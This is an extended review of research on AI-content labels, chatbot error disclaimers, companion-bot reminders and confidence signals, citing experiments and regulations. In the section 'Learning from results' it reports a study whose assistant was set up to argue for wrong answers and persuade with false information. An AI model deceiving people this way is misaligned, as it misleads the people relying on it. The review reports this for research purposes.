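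The *implied authenticity effect* is the idea that labelling some AI content makes people more confident that unlabelled content is real. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it in April 2025 on 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 mock Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six showed real press photographs, and six showed images that someone had made or altered with software, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A third of the participants saw no labels. For the others, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

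Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of images by about 0.27 standard deviations, or about 9 points out of 100. "Misleading" and "AI-generated" worked equally well, although the first is about truth and the second is about origin. Confusing the two did no harm with this set of images, because every labelled picture showed something false.

Unlabelled images gained 0.057 standard deviations, or 1.9 points, about a fifth as much as the labelled ones lost. That gain moves people closer to the truth if the image is a real photograph, but further from it if the image is an AI one that the platform missed. Many people now mistake real photographs for AI images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed British adults a news agency's photograph of a protest in California with no credit line, and 47% thought that AI had made it.

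The German researchers estimated the gain separately for the two kinds of picture, so we can add up the effects on a participant's 12 posts.

| Posts seen by someone with labels | Number | Change in belief that the event happened (points out of 100) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images with a label | 3 | −9 | Towards the truth |
| Real photographs | 6 | +2.4 | Towards the truth |
| AI images without a label | 3 | +1.1 (not significant) | Away from the truth |

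The labels clearly reduced average error. Each event either happened or didn't, so the truth lies at one end of the scale, and each point of movement towards that end removes a point of error. Across the 12 posts, the labels removed about 42 points of error and added about 3. Even if unlabelled AI images gained as much as unlabelled images did on average, the labels would have removed about 39 points and added 6.

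The participants also reacted less strongly to missing labels than they could have. Someone who knew that half of the 12 pictures were fake, and that half of the fakes were labelled, would raise their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled picture was real from one in two to six in nine, a rise of 17 points. The participants didn't know these proportions and could also judge the pictures themselves, but their rise of 1.9 points is too small to suggest that they blindly trusted unlabelled pictures.

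The experiment labelled AI images at random, but on a real platform people who want to deceive others will try to avoid the label. Taking a screenshot is often enough to remove the hidden data that platforms use to recognise AI images. The small gain in belief for unlabelled images would therefore go mostly to fakes made to deceive, while honest users' harmless pictures carried the label. Pawelczyk and colleagues similarly argue that even a small gain in trust could do real harm across a whole platform if much false content has no label.

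The balance also depends on how many fakes a platform labels. If a label takes 9 points off a fake and the lack of one adds 1.9, the platform would have to label about one in six of its fakes for the effects on fakes to cancel out. This assumes that the gain stays the same however rare labels are, but it would probably shrink if people seldom saw them.

Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect on headlines and found none that was statistically significant in either experiment. In their second experiment, the best estimate was a gain of about 0.8 points out of 100, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 2.2. That range includes the German result, a gain of 1.9, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The implied authenticity effect is probably real and small, but neither study was large enough to show whether it also applies to fakes.

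In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, people were less likely to reject false claims with AI pictures when some of those pictures lacked the label than when all of them had it. Wrong labels can also make users trust a platform less. In discussion groups held before the experiment, many of the 18 participants expected to lose confidence in the system if they saw mistakes, and one would have given up on it after a single error.

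### When the label changes little

The label has less effect on whether an argument persuades people. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had GPT-4o write messages supporting four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

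The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed that increase by 0.1 points compared with no label. Given the statistical uncertainty, it could have reduced the increase by at most 1.7 points, less than a fifth. The label didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. People had taken the label in, because about 95% of those in the AI and human groups combined believed what they had read about the author. Among people who saw no author, only 31% thought that AI had written the message.

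The label made people's beliefs about who wrote the message much more accurate but did not change their opinions of the policy. If the arguments were sound, this is a sensible reaction, because learning who made an argument doesn't make it worse. But governments that hope a label will protect voters from mass-produced AI persuasion would be disappointed.

This result may not generalize. The phrase "expert AI model" is more flattering than "AI-generated", and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen topics on which few people had firm views. Knowing where a picture came from also bears directly on whether the event it shows happened, whereas people can judge a policy by weighing the reasons for it. In a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people, an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made readers think the article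 was less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy, but didn't change their support for it.

Labels can also fail because people don't take them in. Adena and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults the same article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics, with either an agency photograph or a close AI copy of it. Some versions had a caption stating the picture's source. Of the people who saw the copy with a caption that began "AI-generated image", only 52% afterwards said that AI had made it, compared with 46% of those who saw the copy with no caption. They had spent an average of more than a minute and a half on the page. Neither the picture nor the caption significantly affected how many people asked for the site's newsletter, which was between 36% and 39% in every group.

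People who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter, even when it was a real photograph. The researchers conclude that beliefs about AI drive behaviour. They may be right, but the experiment randomly assigned pictures and captions, not beliefs, and people who distrust the news might both suspect fakes and decline newsletters. One participant did apply a true caption about the photo to the whole article: "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated."

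### What the rules require

Lawmakers and platforms adopted AI labels while researchers were still running these experiments. In September 2025, China began to require labels on AI-generated text, audio, images and video. Each item must carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The rules punish people for removing a label or for putting one on something a human made. The second penalty would help readers by making labels more reliable, but it is hard to enforce when detection software makes mistakes.

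The EU's AI Act requires visible labels on a narrower range of content. AI companies must mark all the synthetic content their systems produce so that others can detect it, while people who publish a deepfake must clearly disclose it to the audience. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles real people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic". That threshold is closer to what readers care about than whether AI was used, since an obvious cartoon needs no warning. These duties have applied since August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue. A code of practice from June 2026 has one icon for content that AI generated entirely and another for content that it partly modified. No review is due until August 2028.

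President Biden's 2023 executive order promoted standards for marking AI content, but the Trump administration revoked it in 2025. American users therefore depend largely on platforms for labels, and the platforms follow different rules. TikTok requires a label on realistic AI content but not on edits that leave the core meaning unchanged. YouTube asks creators to disclose realistic content that they made or meaningfully altered with software, and puts a more prominent notice on videos about sensitive subjects such as elections.

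Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to label pictures "Made with AI" when their metadata indicated that someone had used an AI tool. After users complained that the label was wrong about their pictures, Meta changed it to "AI info", with a link to details. The new label no longer implies that AI made the whole picture, but it is even coarser. Someone scrolling past can't tell if AI removed a lamp post or invented the street, and few people are likely to follow the link, just as few Chrome users clicked for help with security warnings. Höltervennhoff and colleagues doubt that "AI info" still informs people about the use of AI, or that it will satisfy people whose pictures get the label.

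### What a second icon fixes

The EU's two icons address the mistake that Altay and Gilardi found. Readers who see "partly modified" have less reason to assume that AI did everything, and the experiment on "influenced", "assisted" and "generated" suggests that they would respond to the difference. Some people also want this distinction. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 105 people, nearly all of them American undergraduates, and 24% wanted to know whether AI had made all of an image or only part.

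Finer labels may not improve people's judgements, though. The students in that study rated a detailed label, which named the AI model and warned that the image might not show real events, as clearer and more informative than a bare "AI-generated", but they found the images just as believable with either. More precise wording also doesn't necessarily stop disclosure from lowering trust. *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) tested disclosures of particular uses of AI in news on 683 people. Every disclosure lowered trust, even for minor uses, though some lowered it more than others.

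The icons also need shared definitions, which allergen warnings such as "may contain peanuts" lack. If one publisher calls an AI draft with human edits "partly modified" and another calls it "generated", readers who compare the icons will learn only how each publisher uses them. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' discussion groups recognized this difficulty. Some wanted no label for filters and background touch-ups, while others wanted one for any edit with AI because changing a few pixels can change what a picture means.

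If AI changed the sign in the altered Thunberg photograph, the correct icon is "partly modified", which readers are likely to take as the milder of the two icons. A generated street scene beside an accurate article about house prices would get the stronger one. Anyone who used the icons to decide what to believe would trust the photograph more than the street scene, even though the photograph is the misleading one. No scale of AI involvement can prevent this, however many steps it has, because the amount of AI in a picture is a poor guide to whether the picture deceives.

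A separate label about truth would help more. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI content as false, which had three times the effect of the AI label in their experiment. Lin and Zhang propose adding a notice that nobody has independently verified the information, though they haven't tested it. Platforms have a reason to prefer labels about origin, because software can look for signs of AI in millions of pictures a day, while fact-checking a claim usually takes a person. Platforms can therefore put origin labels on almost everything, but people then use them to judge whether the content is true, which the labels don't cover.

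The two icons also don't help with posts that carry neither. In Pennycook and colleagues' study, the implied truth effect disappeared when true headlines carried a "Verified" label, because readers no longer had to guess what a missing label meant. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label for the same purpose. YouTube already shows a similar notice, "Captured with a camera", on videos whose metadata proves it. The notice would reassure the many people who now mistake real footage for fakes, but it could also correctly appear on real footage of one protest that someone has posted as footage of another.

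## Does "AI can make mistakes" help people decide which answers to trust?

The usual chatbot warning stays on the screen whatever the chatbot answers, unlike the label "AI-generated", which appears on some pictures and not on others. Google's Gemini has a permanent footnote, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", according to BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. OpenAI's ChatGPT warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", opens Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* (2025). Help pages go a little further. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* uses "will make mistakes" instead of "can". Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* warns that Claude can produce quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact.

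In 2023, ChatGPT's warning was "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The software developer Willison (2023) quoted it after a lawyer submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Some people thought the lawyer should have read the warning. Willison thought the warning was clearly inadequate, partly because ChatGPT would also make up new details to support its earlier inventions.

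### What a reader can learn from a warning on every answer

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, roughly the rate that The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* gave for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. All 100 answers carry the disclaimer, so an answer with the disclaimer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as before the reader saw it. If a warning appeared instead on only 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones, an answer with the warning would have an 8 in 17, or 47%, chance of being wrong, and an answer without it would have about a 2% chance.

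The disclaimer can still help a reader who trusts the chatbot too much in general. An answer is worth checking if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm from acting on it, is greater than the effort of checking. Suppose checking takes two minutes and a missed error wastes an hour. A reader who thinks the chatbot errs once in 100 answers expects to lose 0.6 minutes on each answer she doesn't check, so she checks none. If the disclaimer convinces her the rate is one in ten, she expects to lose six minutes on each, so she checks them all. She is better off, but she spends 200 minutes checking 100 answers to catch ten errors. With the selective warning, she could have caught eight of them in 34 minutes.

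It is unclear why the disclaimer would convince her that the chatbot errs once in ten answers, though, because "can make mistakes" is just as true of a chatbot that errs once in 10,000. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in 2025 that OpenAI would keep telling people to double-check answers until its chatbot was provably more reliable than human experts in every field. Users could therefore see the same disclaimer for years while the chatbot improves, just as the varnish's buyers would see the same warning after its maker cut the risk tenfold.

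"Check important info" is more useful than "AI can make mistakes", because a reader usually knows how much an error would matter even if she can't tell how likely it is. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* explains that errors are more likely when a question is ambiguous, the details are complex or specific, or the answer depends on recent information. The on-screen warning leaves out these points, which could help a reader tell a risky answer from a safe one.

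Chatbots also put warnings in the answers themselves. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 AI models and found that 85% recommended consulting a professional, while 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. The warnings depended largely on who was asking. 95% of answers to patients and caregivers recommended a professional, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians asking about the same cases. That difference makes sense, since clinicians are professionals themselves. But patients who get this advice in nearly every answer can't use it to tell which answers are doubtful.

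### Rejecting bad advice without rejecting good advice

*Over-reliance* is accepting an AI's wrong answers, and *under-reliance* is rejecting its right ones. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and relying on one's own judgment when it is wrong. A warning that makes people equally doubtful of every answer reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 400 Americans, recruited online, to each answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. People first answered alone, then read advice from the AI model GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a small bonus for good answers. The researchers made the advice bad about as often as it was good.

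One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a sentence at the end reminding them to verify it, because the chatbot might not know their full situation. A third saw highlights on the words the model had been least certain of, and a fourth saw the advice without its final answer, so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

The analysis covered only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer, since otherwise there was nothing to decide. The *appropriate reliance ratio* is the rate at which people followed advice that would improve their answer, divided by the rate at which they followed advice that wouldn't. A ratio of 1 means people were just as likely to follow bad advice as good.

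| Logic questions | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62* |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38%* | 1.35 |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 37%* | 1.54 |

*Significantly different from plain advice

Highlighting and removing the answer made people less likely to follow bad advice. They also followed good advice less often, but that drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed. It was also the only condition in which people's confidence rose less after following bad advice than after following good advice.

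The result is encouraging for disclaimers, but it may be a fluke. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio for three interventions, using one measure on the logic questions and three definitions of following advice on the estimates. Only this one of the 12 comparisons was significant (p = 0.04), and if no intervention had any effect, an average of 0.6 would be significant by chance. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how many logic questions they finally got right. Overall, people got 36% right alone and 46% after advice, but would have got 62% by always choosing the better of their own answer and the advice.

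On the estimation task, the disclaimer reduced reliance on good and bad suggestions more evenly. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who first guessed 400, read a suggestion of 800 and settled on 600 had moved halfway. With plain advice, people adopted 47% of good suggestions and 32% of bad ones almost completely. With the disclaimer, those shares fell to 39% and 21%. Only the fall for bad suggestions was statistically significant, and no intervention significantly improved the ratio on this task.

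Relying less on advice does more harm when the advice is usually good. Suppose a person and the AI disagree on 100 logic questions, and people follow advice at the rates in the table. If the advice is good in 50 cases, people wrongly follow or reject it about 45 times with plain advice and about 43 times with highlighting. If it is good in 90 cases, they do so about 36 times with plain advice and about 47 times with highlighting. In practice, people would probably follow a better AI more often, but a warning that helps with an unreliable chatbot could still do harm with a good one.

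Unlike the footnotes that companies use, the disclaimer in the experiment was part of the advice, and people saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues expect its effect to fade with repetition, as attention to browser warnings does.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false answers from AI, describes an experiment in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Showing some of them the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much of its advice they took. The review concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers. By contrast, people in a study of three kinds of task caught more errors after reading where the AI tended to fail.

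Companies may also hope that a disclaimer will protect them in court, but Blanchard and colleagues doubt that it helps much. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site.

### More detail lowers trust but doesn't guide it

A longer warning could give readers the information that one sentence leaves out. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 American adults in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. A baseline group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some cards covered general AI risks and others risks specific to health, and some people also read about how chatbots work and why the risks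 arise. Everyone then saw the same five conversations, about diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

People who had read the cards trusted AI less for health information. Their average rating was 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 in the baseline group, a moderate effect (d = −0.45). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how chatbots work made no clear difference. But people who had read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions (3.85 on average, against 3.97 in the baseline group, a difference that was not significant).

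Comments after the cards suggest why. Many people concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. Some concluded that AI can't be trusted at all, and others thought the bad answers were unrealistic because their own chatbot did better.

Confidence isn't always a good sign, either. In the baseline group, the people who knew least about AI trusted it most and were most certain about when to use it. The cards brought their trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed people, which may be an improvement. Only people who knew more about AI became more confident after reading the cards.

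Every group in the study saw a warning, so it can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect. It shows what detailed information adds to a one-line disclaimer. It also measured general trust, not whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, so we can't tell whether trust fell too much or too little.

### Most people already know

A disclaimer can only correct people who don't know that AI makes mistakes, and by 2025 they were a minority in the United States. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. 70% said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. AI users and non-users gave similar answers.

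Respondents also marked words they liked or disliked in sample notices. The phrase "AI can make mistakes" got about 1.5 likes for every dislike, compared with 4 for "Verify the results". Kelley and colleagues recommend that companies avoid vague, repeated warnings and give clear advice on checking. Some respondents also wanted details about the risk, such as how often AI is wrong and which kinds of answer are more reliable.

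But people may like a notice that doesn't help them. Respondents also favoured phrases such as "constantly improving", which don't help a reader judge whether to believe an answer. Some of the researchers work at Google, which has an interest in replacing warnings with encouragement, but the medical students' experiment also suggests that the warnings do little.

About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI's answers said they did so at least sometimes. The true share is probably lower, because people tend to overstate good habits. About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. That catches obvious errors, but Kelley and colleagues point out that people who do this may not check answers whose errors are all hard to spot.

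### Learning from results

People might still learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot, even if a general warning isn't enough. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with American university students. The students first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then each discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. The instructions warned everyone that "The advisor may not always be correct" and told them to think critically.

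In the largest experiment, the assistant was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Gave up their correct answer, with feedback | Gave up their correct answer, without feedback |
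|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who got feedback trusted the reliable assistant much more than the unreliable one. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference, and the unreliable assistant was, if anything, slightly more persuasive. An earlier experiment without feedback had a similar result. On a fifth question that students had been unsure about, 90% accepted the assistant's answer if it had been right four times and 89% if it had been wrong four times.

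All the participants had read that the advisor might be wrong, so the warning did not make up for the missing feedback. As in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, every group saw a warning, so we can't tell whether it reduced trust at all. The assistant was also told to persuade as effectively as possible, even with false information, which is not how companies normally set up a chatbot.

Even from good feedback, students learned only how reliable the assistant was in general. Those who had seen it get four answers right were the most likely to give up their own correct answer when it got the fifth question wrong. Their trust was reasonable given its record, but they couldn't tell from that record that the fifth answer was wrong.

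Outside an experiment, people often get no feedback, because they ask chatbots about things they don't know themselves. Advice to double-check could help, since checking also teaches them how reliable the chatbot is. If a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong, someone who checks 30 answers chosen at random will find at least one error about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If they check only suspicious answers, they will learn only how often it makes mistakes they can spot. One respondent in Kelley and colleagues' survey checked answers at first, then stopped as trust grew. Stopping makes sense if the earlier checks covered the same kinds of question the person asks now.

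### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Another uniform warning reminds people that they are talking to a machine. California requires it for companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. Under Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, operators must clearly notify users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. They must always tell this to users they know are minors. During a continuing conversation, they must also remind those minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

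The notice is clearly useful to someone who thinks a person is writing the messages. But most people who sign up for an AI companion presumably know what it is, so the notice gives them no new information. They may be attached to the chatbot anyway. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study, who evidently knew that ChatGPT isn't human, said they would not use it at all if it didn't seem so humanlike.

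That study is some indirect evidence that reminders may not do much. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship. Companionship was the only one of five uses for which every group preferred the chatbot, whatever they had read. The cards described many risks, and the study did not test a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, so a reminder in the middle of a long conversation could work differently. The experiment on AI-written policy messages also found that people could understand that an AI had written a message and be just as persuaded by it.

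The strongest argument for the reminder is that people can know something without keeping it in mind. A teenager who has been confiding in a chatbot for three hours may need to hear it again, especially if the chatbot has talked as though it had feelings. The suggestion to take a break could also help without changing any belief, just as Chrome's redesigned warning led people to safer choices they didn't fully understand. But a lonely person who already knows the chatbot isn't a person may find the reminder painful, and might stop confiding in it with no one else to talk to. Repeating the reminder only every three hours should limit habituation, but a teenager who chats for an hour every evening may never see it repeated.

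For the most serious danger, the same law has a more selective rule, which requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. The referral depends on what a person has written, so it can reach the people who need it without appearing to everyone else. People whose distress the system fails to recognise would still see only the general reminders.

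## Do people judge better when an AI reports its uncertainty answer by answer?

A chatbot could also warn only about the answers it is most likely to have got wrong. Suppose a reader gets 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and has time to check 20. If every answer carries the same disclaimer, she picks 20 at random and finds two errors on average. If the chatbot flags 20 answers, including eight of the wrong ones, she can check those and find eight errors.

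If the flags are no better than chance, they cover two of the wrong answers, so a reader who follows them does no better than with the disclaimer. She does worse if she would otherwise have checked more. Suppose she would have checked 50 answers at random and found five errors. If she assumes unflagged answers are safe, she checks only the 20 flagged ones and finds two. If a check takes two minutes and a missed error wastes an hour, as in the last section, she saves an hour of checking but loses three hours to the extra errors she misses.

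A reader who switches to checking only flagged answers finds more errors than before if the share of errors that are flagged is larger than the share of answers she used to check. Flags that cover 80% of the errors would help almost anyone, while flags that cover 20% would help only people who used to check less than 20% of the answers.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead. If a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is about 0.36 and the geometric mean about 0.78. Both figures can be calculated for every answer, but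 they measure how probable the wording is, not whether the answer is true. A model might split its probability between "begin" and "start" in a sentence that is certainly true, or put nearly all of it on a wrong date.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning, even if their wording differs. This takes more computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. The simplest method, which works with any chatbot, is to ask the model how confident it is as a percentage. However, the model generates the percentage as it generates any other text, and rewording the request can change it.

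Readers also pick up unrequested signals of uncertainty, such as "probably" or a refusal to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating these signals as interchangeable. A model's token probabilities can match its accuracy well while its stated percentages don't, or the reverse.

A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. But a well-calibrated model can still fail to show readers which answers to check. If a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right and labels every one "90% confident", it is perfectly calibrated, but a reader who can check only 20 answers learns no more from the labels than from a disclaimer on every answer. She needs the wrong answers to have lower confidence than the right ones.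 Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Overstating every confidence figure by 30 points would make a model badly calibrated but wouldn't change its AUROC.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration in practice. That seems right for someone deciding whether to use a single answer, who needs to know whether answers given 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Ranking matters more for someone deciding which answers to check first.

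### How good are the estimates?

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a large gap between a model's stated confidence and its success rate. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 62%, and it settled nine of them, or 10%.

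The model's stated probabilities were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. Its *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), was 0.351, while guessing 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Lower is better. Its ranking of the problems was still of some use. The model settled four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, though with only nine successes the plausible range runs from about 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.91. Forecasting whether you can prove something new is much harder than judging an answer you have already written. The model also chose the problems because it rated its chances highly, which would exaggerate its overconfidence.

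The best models do much better on questions with known answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. It would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% for every answer, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The volunteer was right less often (70.5%) but was better at judging which answers were right.

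Five of the 15 models scored worse than a person who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence each time. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among Google's most recent. A quarter of the questions were deliberately unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It is easier to recognise answers to these as guesses than to spot a subtle mistake in a calculation. Several of these models now have successors, which might do better.

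Part of the problem comes from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared raw and chatbot versions of six models that anyone can download. The chatbots answered more questions correctly, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 6 percentage points to 22. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer placed in the user's message, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on the confidence measure. Presenting the answer as the user's when asking for a confidence figure therefore improved calibration without retraining. These were fairly small models, and the biggest commercial ones may behave differently.

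Developers have had little reason to fix this. Most benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so models score higher by guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Another AI can rate the answers instead, but its ratings may be a weak signal too. In *HoT* (2025), an AI judge rated facts that other models had highlighted in their answers. It gave a low rating to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. If whole answers followed the same pattern, flagging the low-rated ones would catch one or two of our reader's 10 wrong answers, along with five or six of the 90 right ones. About 20% of the flagged answers would be wrong, twice the overall rate, but most wrong answers would not be flagged.

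Ordinary hedging can be even less informative, because hedges that appear in nearly every response amount to a uniform warning. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models interpreted ambiguous social situations, and 63 of 72 responses used words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but built the answer around one interpretation.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Even well-placed hedges help only if people respond to them sensibly. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests of this, in which 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional search engine based on Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. In two groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

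People who saw the AI's answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. Those who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% right, which was significantly better, and those who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9%, which was not significantly different from the group without hedges. People who had no AI did at least as well as any of these groups, at 74.2%, because the AI was wrong half the time.

| Share who answered correctly | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
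|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear, but..." | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Because the hedges were placed at random, they didn't show people which answers were wrong. They helped because the AI was wrong half the time. Like the highlighting in the last section, they could lower accuracy with a better AI. If the AI were right nine times in ten and people reacted to its hedges the same way, a random first-person hedge would lower their accuracy by about 2 percentage points (0.9 × −3.0 + 0.1 × 8.4), and an impersonal one by about 9 (0.9 × −11.7 + 0.1 × 15.2).

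The first-person hedges also seem to have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, 43.6% of the group shown first-person hedges answered correctly, compared with 33.0% of people who never saw a hedge. This is the opposite of the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some headlines made people trust the rest more. The comparison was exploratory, though, and the impersonal hedges had no such effect.

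Most participants who saw hedges thought the system couldn't answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected it was hedging to avoid liability or to seem more human. Anyone who suspects this has little reason to treat a hedged answer as less reliable than the others.

Small changes in an answer's wording can make a large difference to how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for different opening phrases.

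| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean much the same, but their results differed by 16 points. A developer who wanted readers to follow an answer as often as it is right would have to test phrases on people, because dictionary definitions would be little help. Patients had the same trouble with side effects described as "common".

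### Marking words, steps or whole answers

Numbers and colours avoid the vagueness of words and let a chatbot mark the doubtful part of a long answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this on 192 Americans, nearly all with a university degree and none with a medical job. Each answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that got four of them right. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web.

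One group saw the answers without any measure of uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing one score for the whole answer, which the model had supplied when asked. A third saw a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the words shaded red, with darker red where the model's token probabilities were lower.

| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
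|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

*Significantly different from no uncertainty shown

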